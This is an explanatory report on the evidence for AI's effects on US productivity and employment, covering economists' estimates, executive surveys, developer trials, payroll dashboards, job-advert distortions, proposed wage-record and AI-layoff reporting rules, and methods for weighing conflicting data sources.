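Most economists studying the recent pickup in productivity attribute only a small part of it to AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that the causes were mostly in place before generative AI spread. Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees signs of higher productivity from AI "if you squint" in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, but calls them debatable and not large. He estimates that AI has done more so far by increasing demand, with data center construction and the accompanying stock market boom raising GDP by about 0.6%. This complicates the productivity test, because when demand jumps, existing staff often produce more per hour until their employer can hire.

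In July, Furman had estimated that AI contributed about half a percentage point to productivity growth in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Productivity grew by roughly 14% over those years, so AI would account for about 1/28 of the growth. The same article quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who found no AI miracle. By Mihov's calculation, the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from greater efficiency, and efficiency was falling in 2026. The strong third quarter came after that interview, so his claim about 2026 needs checking again.

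National averages can hide replacement in a few industries. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs research that found output per worker rising fast in some AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrank. This is closer to what displacement should look like, and it is some evidence against the rival explanation that exposed industries simply had a slump, because in a slump output should fall along with jobs.

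Output per worker can rise while output falls. *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and four other economists, found this pattern in computer-heavy industries, leaving out computer makers. Where productivity had grown faster in those industries, output had fallen and employment had fallen even more. If an industry's output drops by 10% and its employment by 20%, output per worker rises by 12.5%. The economists doubted that computers were driving a productivity revolution there, since an industry that becomes much more efficient should be able to lower its prices and sell more. Competition from imports or the closure of the weakest factories could produce the same figures. For AI-heavy industries, then, it matters whether output has held up, not only whether output per worker has risen.

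Official accounts don't yet have a separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) tried to estimate its effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, as displacement would. However, the model also associates AI with a shift toward younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the payroll data suggest, and Highfill and Samuels qualify its results with an alternative.

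Workers received 52.7% of output as pay in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. AI that replaced workers would lower this share. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the rise in capital owners' share as a long-running trend, and as of its June report it had found no break in the growth of overall efficiency.

### Believed and measured gains

People who use AI usually report larger gains than other evidence confirms. Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs how much AI had raised output per worker at their firms in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated a second figure from those answers:

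implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

This came to only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected a gain of 3.0%, but their forecasts of revenue and employment implied 1.8%. The difference does not depend on how the researchers converted answer ranges into numbers.

Baslandze and colleagues think that the extra output will probably reach revenue later and that some quality improvements don't show up in sales. They point out that the gain reported for 2025 matches the one implied for 2026. That would fit a delay of about a year, but the 2026 figure was a forecast by the same executives, who may have been too optimistic both times. Prices could also explain part of the difference. If AI lets every accounting firm do 2% more work and competition forces them to cut prices by 2%, revenue stays about the same even though clients get more.

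Even the smaller figure, a gain of 0.6% in 2025 alone, would exceed Furman's estimate of half a point for all the years since 2019. Executives may be giving AI credit for improvements that would have happened anyway, or Furman's estimate may be too low.

A trial with programmers shows that people can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. In early 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

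That result is out of date because the tools have improved greatly. In a later round that METR reported in early 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though chance could explain the difference in both groups. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it helped them most. The first trial still shows that sensible people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, which is a reason to be cautious about executives' beliefs about its effect on a whole firm.

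Large, real gains on single tasks can also have little effect on national productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman found productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful link across the economy. If people do 30% more per hour in tasks that take up 2% of all working time, the same total output needs about 0.5% fewer hours. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) similarly said that a minimal national effect was unsurprising while adoption was low.

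### Do effects always lag?

Brookings states the usual argument that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data only years or decades later, once businesses had adapted. This is true of electricity and computers, but people chose those examples because they eventually succeeded. Supersonic passenger jets also had little effect on productivity in their first years, and they never had much effect later. Early productivity figures can be weak whether or not a technology goes on to transform the economy, so they can't show whether AI will.

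The length of the delay also depends on where one looks. When a city's telephone exchange switched to dialing, demand for young operators there collapsed at once, while the number of operators nationally kept rising for years. Some firms today are probably well past the start of the J-curve. Furman suggested in July that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it, while most had not used it on a large scale and others had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. A national average combines all three groups, so a study of the successful 10% could find AI's effects before they appear in the average.

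The delay is hard to reconcile with some claims that AI has already eliminated jobs. It is hard to argue both that AI caused the drop in hiring within months of ChatGPT's release and that it is too soon to see AI in the productivity figures. Both could be true if employers stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, since productivity would not yet have risen.

The larger problem is that a delay of unstated length can excuse any result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have a large effect on employment, and that if it does, the effect is equally likely to become visible in any of the ten years from 2024 to 2033. If nothing has appeared by the end of 2026, three of the ten chances have gone, and the probability should fall to

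0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41, or 41%

If no effect has appeared by the end of 2030, the estimate should be 23%. People who expect a delay are therefore right that three years without a visible effect are weak evidence against a large one, but those years still count as evidence. Someone who predicts a delayed effect without saying when it should appear never has to lower their estimate.

Some forecasts include a date. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed and expects hiring and firing to stay low for one more year. If layoffs in exposed jobs are still low in 2028, that forecast will have been wrong, or at least early. Goldman's research also suggests that job losses from new technology tend not to come until a recession, according to Human Resources Director. This is plausible, because firms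 that have put off unpopular cuts often make them when sales fall. But the claim can't be tested without a recession, and during one many people would lose their jobs for other reasons. Better evidence would come after the recession, if output in exposed industries recovered but employment didn't.

The finance chiefs' answers about 2026 will provide one of the clearest tests of whether revenue follows AI's benefits by about a year. If it does, those answers should imply a gain of around 1.8%. If they again imply only 0.6% while the finance chiefs report that AI made their workers 3% more productive, a one-year delay will no longer explain the difference.

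## Indicators that could show displacement early

Nobody can check the finance chiefs' forecasts for 2026 until the year is over, and most of the studies so far describe events at least a year old. A state that funds retraining would like to know sooner. A good early indicator would pass five tests:

- It comes out within about two months.
- It covers everyone, including people at start-ups and people whom nobody hired.
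- It shows age and occupation together.
- It is hard to game, meaning that the people who supply the numbers gain nothing by changing them.
- It helps to separate AI from other causes, for example by showing which employers use AI.

The ratings in the table are judgments based on each source's strengths and weaknesses. The last three indicators are only proposals at the national level.

| Indicator | Timely | Covers everyone | Age and occupation | Hard to game | Separates AI from other causes |
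|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's dashboard of ADP payrolls | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
| Yale tracker, based on the household survey (CPS) | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Official survey of hires and separations (JOLTS) | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Wage records by age and industry (QWI) | Poor | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| California's unemployment claims by occupation | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
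| Online job adverts | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Proposed: wage records with occupation | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Proposed: business surveys linked to wage records | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Proposed: federal reports of AI layoffs | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a strength in one column can't make up for a failure in another. The official survey of hires and separations is quick, broad and reliable, but it doesn't record occupations, so it can't show whether the jobs exposed to AI are the ones where hiring is falling. No indicator rates "good" in the last column. In the Brookings review, Kolko warns of "streetlamp bias", the habit of studying whatever the available data cover. Current data show far more about who has a job than about which employers use AI.

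### Dashboards and trackers

The Canaries Dashboard, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research update monthly, comes closest to passing. It tracks employment by age and exposure to AI at a fixed set of ADP's clients. According to the lab's June report, since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

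The dashboard includes only firms with unbroken ADP records over a five-year window, which moves forward a month with each release. A firm that leaves ADP drops out of the whole history, and another may enter it. A small change between releases can therefore come from a change in the firms included, so comparing months within one release is safer than comparing figures from different releases. The lab plans to expand and reweight the sample, which should improve its coverage but will also create a break in the series.

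The dashboard shows correlations, and its raw charts could have suggested displacement by AI too early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' February 2026 update to their study found that, with their broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says other causes probably explain the earlier declines. Someone who saw the real fall in young people's employment in the raw figures in 2023 and blamed AI would probably have been wrong.

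The least exposed jobs need watching too. In the past year, young women's employment at these firms fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, a difference of less than 2 points, so something besides AI was evidently reducing it. Young men's employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and grew by 1.1% in the least exposed fifth, a difference of about 4 points.

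The lab also runs an Adoption Monitor, which collects surveys of AI use, and a Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 national series for signs that AI is driving explosive economic growth. As of May 2026, seven series showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital owners' share of income, whose long rise might well have happened without chatbots.

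Watching many series also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 12 unrelated series had a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%

The Yale tracker's strengths and weaknesses are nearly the opposite of the ADP dashboard's. It covers the whole country, but it pools workers of all ages, so it is unlikely to show the beginning of displacement among young people. It would show displacement that had spread to most age groups, so as long as its lines stay flat, displacement probably hasn't spread that far.

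Trackers would be easier to compare if they all sorted occupations the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) now provides an official scheme, though researchers who adopt it will still need to check their results against other scores.

### Hires, separations and claims

Hires react to a change much faster than headcount does. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers and employers normally hire 250 a year, just enough to replace those who leave or grow too old for the group. If employers cut hiring by 20%, after three months they will have hired 50 people instead of about 62, but headcount will be down only about 1%. An analyst following headcount might wait a year to be confident of a change that the hiring figures showed in the first quarter.

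Hiring rates are useful only for large groups, because small counts are noisy. A count of 62 hires typically varies by about 13% through chance alone. ADP's files are large enough, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already used them to calculate hiring rates by age and AI exposure. Adding those rates to the monthly dashboard would probably be the cheapest improvement available.

The official Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) samples about 16,000 workplaces. Equitable Growth notes in its review of federal data that JOLTS reports hires and separations by industry and region but not by occupation. The review concludes that no single source can reliably show when firms are shrinking by not replacing people who leave.

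Unemployment claims data is available quickly and, in California, includes occupations. But the number of claims from occupations highly exposed to AI can depend heavily on how exposure is defined. For its monthly tracker in September 2026, the California Policy Lab counted an average of 49,900 claims a month from these occupations when it ranked exposure by what AI could do, and 65,300 when it ranked exposure by how people use Claude. The first average had fallen by 4.4% over the previous month, and the second by 9.1%.

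Those are three-month averages, which smooth out noise but delay the signal. If claims jumped by 30% and stayed there, the average would be up 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and the full 30% only in the third. The average can also fall while monthly claims rise. In the same update, seasonally adjusted claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly in September, but their three-month average fell.

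Employers can also somewhat manipulate the number of unemployment claims. According to Equitable Growth, some discourage former staff from claiming because claims can raise the employer's taxes. The larger problem is still that someone who was never hired can't claim.

### Job adverts

Employers advertise a job before they fill it, so adverts should show a change in hiring plans before payroll records do. The National Labor Exchange, a database run by state workforce agencies and an employers' association, collects online adverts daily. But adverts miss jobs that employers fill through personal contacts or promotion. They also measure hiring only if the relationship between adverts and hires stays steady, which AI has made less likely.

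*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a large experiment on an online labor market in which randomly chosen employers could start from an AI-written first draft of their job advert. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches between employers and workers did not rise. The extra adverts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the texts were more generic.

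An effect of that size could hide a large fall in demand. If AI drafts raise the number of adverts by 19% and employers' real hiring plans shrink by 16%, the number of adverts doesn't change:

0.84 × 1.19 ≈ 1.00

The experiment took place on a single online marketplace, and a large company that needs budget approval for each post may not react the same way. The distortion would also stop growing once most employers used such tools. Until then, if technology and finance firms use AI drafts more than restaurants and builders do, adverts for exposed jobs would make hiring for those jobs look stronger than it is.

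Equitable Growth cites a 2024 analysis that found that employers never intended to fill 18% to 22% of online listings. With 100 real vacancies, there would be about 122 listings if the share were 18% and about 128 if it were 22%. A rise from 18% to 22% would therefore increase the number of listings by about 5% without any new vacancies.

Application counts can also rise without any displacement. If AI lets each job seeker send 60 applications instead of 20, employers receive three times as many, and the job market looks three times as crowded although nobody has lost a job. A tailored cover letter also used to show that an applicant was serious. When software can write one in seconds, employers have to look for other signs, such as work history, which beginners don't have. That could make it harder for young people to get hired even if AI does none of the work they are applying for.

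Job adverts are still useful for comparing occupations over a few months and for spotting firms that recruit AI specialists. Researchers could also use payroll data to track hires per advert. If that ratio falls, a rise in adverts no longer means a rise in hiring.

### Adding occupation to wage records

The most valuable proposal would add each employee's occupation to the wage records that employers already send to their state. Researchers could then repeat the ADP study on nearly all employees, including those at start-ups.

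Only a small set of states collects workers' occupations in wage records, according to Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too*. Alaska has done so since the 1980s, originally to train residents for jobs in oil and gas. For *The case for enhanced wage records* (Evermore and Raderman, 2026), state officials described how they use wage records that include occupation, hours or place of work. Brookings reports that the study included officials from ten states that comprehensively collect at least one of these items.

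The extra information states collect isn't always accurate. Officials often mentioned employers who list their entire staff under one code, such as a hospital that reports its nurses and cleaners as doctors. If many software companies coded everyone as a developer, laying off office cleaners would look like a loss of programming jobs. Some states are considering asking for job titles instead and letting software assign the codes, much as ADP does.

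Money is another obstacle. The federal funding that state unemployment agencies use to plan their budgets has fallen by about a third since the mid-2000s, after adjusting for inflation. States that use that funding to pay for the extra questions can't always make answers compulsory. Companies that operate in several states, and the payroll companies that fill in their forms, object to having different forms in different states. Evermore and Raderman name ADP among the firms whose cooperation would decide whether the idea works.

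The proposal has support from different political camps but no national mandate. In June, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, published a model state law, the *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), which would require an occupation code, hours, work location and worker type for each employee. In July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, urged senators to add occupation to the records, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

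Even perfect linked records would not give an early warning, because researchers get them four to six months late. States that start collecting occupations in 2027 would also have no 2022 figures for comparison. Alaska has those figures, so it could offer a first test, although its small, oil-dependent economy is not typical.

### Linking AI use to jobs

Occupation codes would improve the count but would not show whether AI was the cause. For that, researchers need to know which employers use AI and what happened to their staff. The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks and also holds the linked wage records, but Equitable Growth reports that nobody has joined the survey to those records. Palagashvili recommended this kind of link to the senators as well.

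Linking firms' survey answers about AI use to their payroll records would be a better test than comparing occupations, because it would show whether hiring fell most at the firms that adopted AI. But most firms don't respond to the survey, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a firm with one chatbot subscription from one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Firms that adopt AI also differ from others in many ways, so this would not prove that AI caused any drop in hiring.

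Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, are behind the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks introduced in December 2025 and a Senate subcommittee discussed in July 2026. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and encourage companies to voluntarily share data on their AI use, according to Roll Call. Companies with nothing to hide would be the most likely to share their data. The department has already announced plans for such a hub, so that part of the bill may happen without a vote.

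### Making employers report AI layoffs

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025 to have employers report AI's effects directly. Under the draft described by CIO Dive, public companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to disclose how many people they had laid off largely because of AI. The Labor Department would compile the reports and publish the results, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Three House members introduced a version in June 2026, and in early December Giella still listed the proposal among bills in Congress.

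The reports would arrive faster than wage records, but Fox News points out that smaller businesses might be exempt and that the system relies on companies to report accurately. "Largely" is also a matter of judgment, so two firms that made the same cut for the same reasons could answer differently. No employer mentioned AI in the first year that New York's layoff notices included a similar question. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

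The reports would be more useful if they included hiring, because most of the job loss seems to come from employers hiring fewer people. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version of the bill, says it would cover hiring shifts and retraining as well as layoffs. Employers would then have to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, which is harder than counting layoffs.

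States are moving faster than Congress to track layoffs linked to AI. Connecticut's law, which took effect in October, requires employers filing layoff notices to disclose whether AI or other technology played a part. California's takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a quarterly summary of the job losses that employers attribute to technology. If the same national employer reports AI layoffs in one state and none in another, the difference will help show how the forms affect what employers report.

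### Combining sources that disagree

Until better data exist, analysts have to work with sources that contradict each other. Cajner and colleagues combined ADP's job totals with the official ones by giving more weight to the source with less random error. The same idea can include bias, an error that pushes a figure in one direction and doesn't shrink as the sample grows:

total error² = random error² + bias²

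Each source then gets a weight proportional to 1 / total error².

For young workers in 2022–2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was −0.132 in the ADP files and −0.022 in the American Community Survey (ACS), which has a standard error of 0.017. Nobody knows the bias of either source, so the bias figures here are only illustrative. Suppose ADP's figure could be off by 0.05 because its clients are unusual, and leave out its random error to keep the example simple. If the ACS has no bias, the squared errors are 0.0025 for ADP and about 0.0003 for the ACS. ADP gets 10% of the weight and the ACS 90%:

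0.10 × (−0.132) + 0.90 × (−0.022) ≈ −0.03

The ACS could also be biased, for instance because of its new population weights. The table shows how much the answer depends on whether the ACS is biased.

| Assumed bias in ADP | Assumed bias in the ACS | Weight on ADP | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 10% | −0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 32% | −0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 53% | −0.08 |

Every row uses the same data and differs only in a guess about the ACS, but changing that guess more than doubles the estimated gap. A larger survey would barely help. With ten times as many respondents, the standard error of the ACS would fall from 0.017 to about 0.005, but with a bias of 0.03, its total error would fall only from 0.034 to 0.030.

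Under the assumptions in the first row, the two sources should typically differ by about 0.05, but they differ by 0.11. So at least one source's error is probably larger than assumed, or the sources describe different groups of workers, in which case an average of the two would not describe either group.

Weighting also treats each bias as equally likely to go in either direction, but here there are reasons to think ADP's sample overstates the national gap and the new ACS weights understate it. It is better to correct errors like these first, as far as possible, and use weighting only for the errors that remain.

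### A sequence of signs

Several indicators together could establish displacement if they moved in the order that displacement would produce, but no single indicator can. Hiring should fall before layoffs rise, because employers can stop hiring at little cost, while layoffs are expensive and unpopular.

| Sign | Where to look | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring falls in exposed jobs, most at firms that adopt AI | Payroll files; business surveys linked to wage records | Hiring of young people has fallen, but studies of adopters disagree |
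| The fall appears in near-complete records | Wage records | Yes for young workers by industry; not yet tested nationally by occupation |
| It reaches older workers | Payroll files; household surveys | Muted signs up to age 34 |
| Separations and unemployment claims rise in exposed jobs | JOLTS; claims by occupation | No general rise |
| Output in exposed industries holds up | National accounts by industry | In some AI-heavy industries, output per worker has risen while payrolls shrank |

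The hiring shortfall among young workers moves into older age bands as those workers age, so a gap among older workers doesn't necessarily mean that displacement has spread to them. By late 2026, reduced hiring since ChatGPT's release could explain a gap among people in their late twenties, but not among those aged 30 to 34. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports muted evidence of similar patterns up to age 34. If a clear gap emerges among those aged 30 to 34, employers are either cutting more experienced staff or hiring fewer of them, and both would strengthen the case for displacement.

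At every stage, output helps to distinguish displacement from an ordinary slump, because AI could keep output steady with fewer people. But offshoring or older software could do the same, which is why it is important to compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't.

The indicators may not move in this order. If a company closed a whole call center in one month without first slowing its hiring, unemployment claims would rise first. A recession could also bring all the layoffs at once.

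Some patterns would count against displacement. The clearest would be if hiring of young people in exposed jobs recovered when hiring picked up generally, while AI use kept growing. Another would be if output in exposed industries fell about as fast as employment. If remote work were the cause, hiring should hold up in jobs that AI can do but people can't do from home, such as bank teller, and fall in remote jobs with little exposure to AI. If hiring fell equally at firms that use AI and firms that don't, that would be weaker evidence against displacement, since firms that don't yet use AI may freeze hiring because they expect to use it.

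Analysts should decide in advance which result would change their minds, and one such test needs no new data. The Current Population Survey, averaged over a full year, should clearly show whether the share of employed young people who work in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 5 points, as it has in the ADP files. If the survey shows a fall of 1 point or less, the ADP gap isn't national, even if it exists among ADP's clients.
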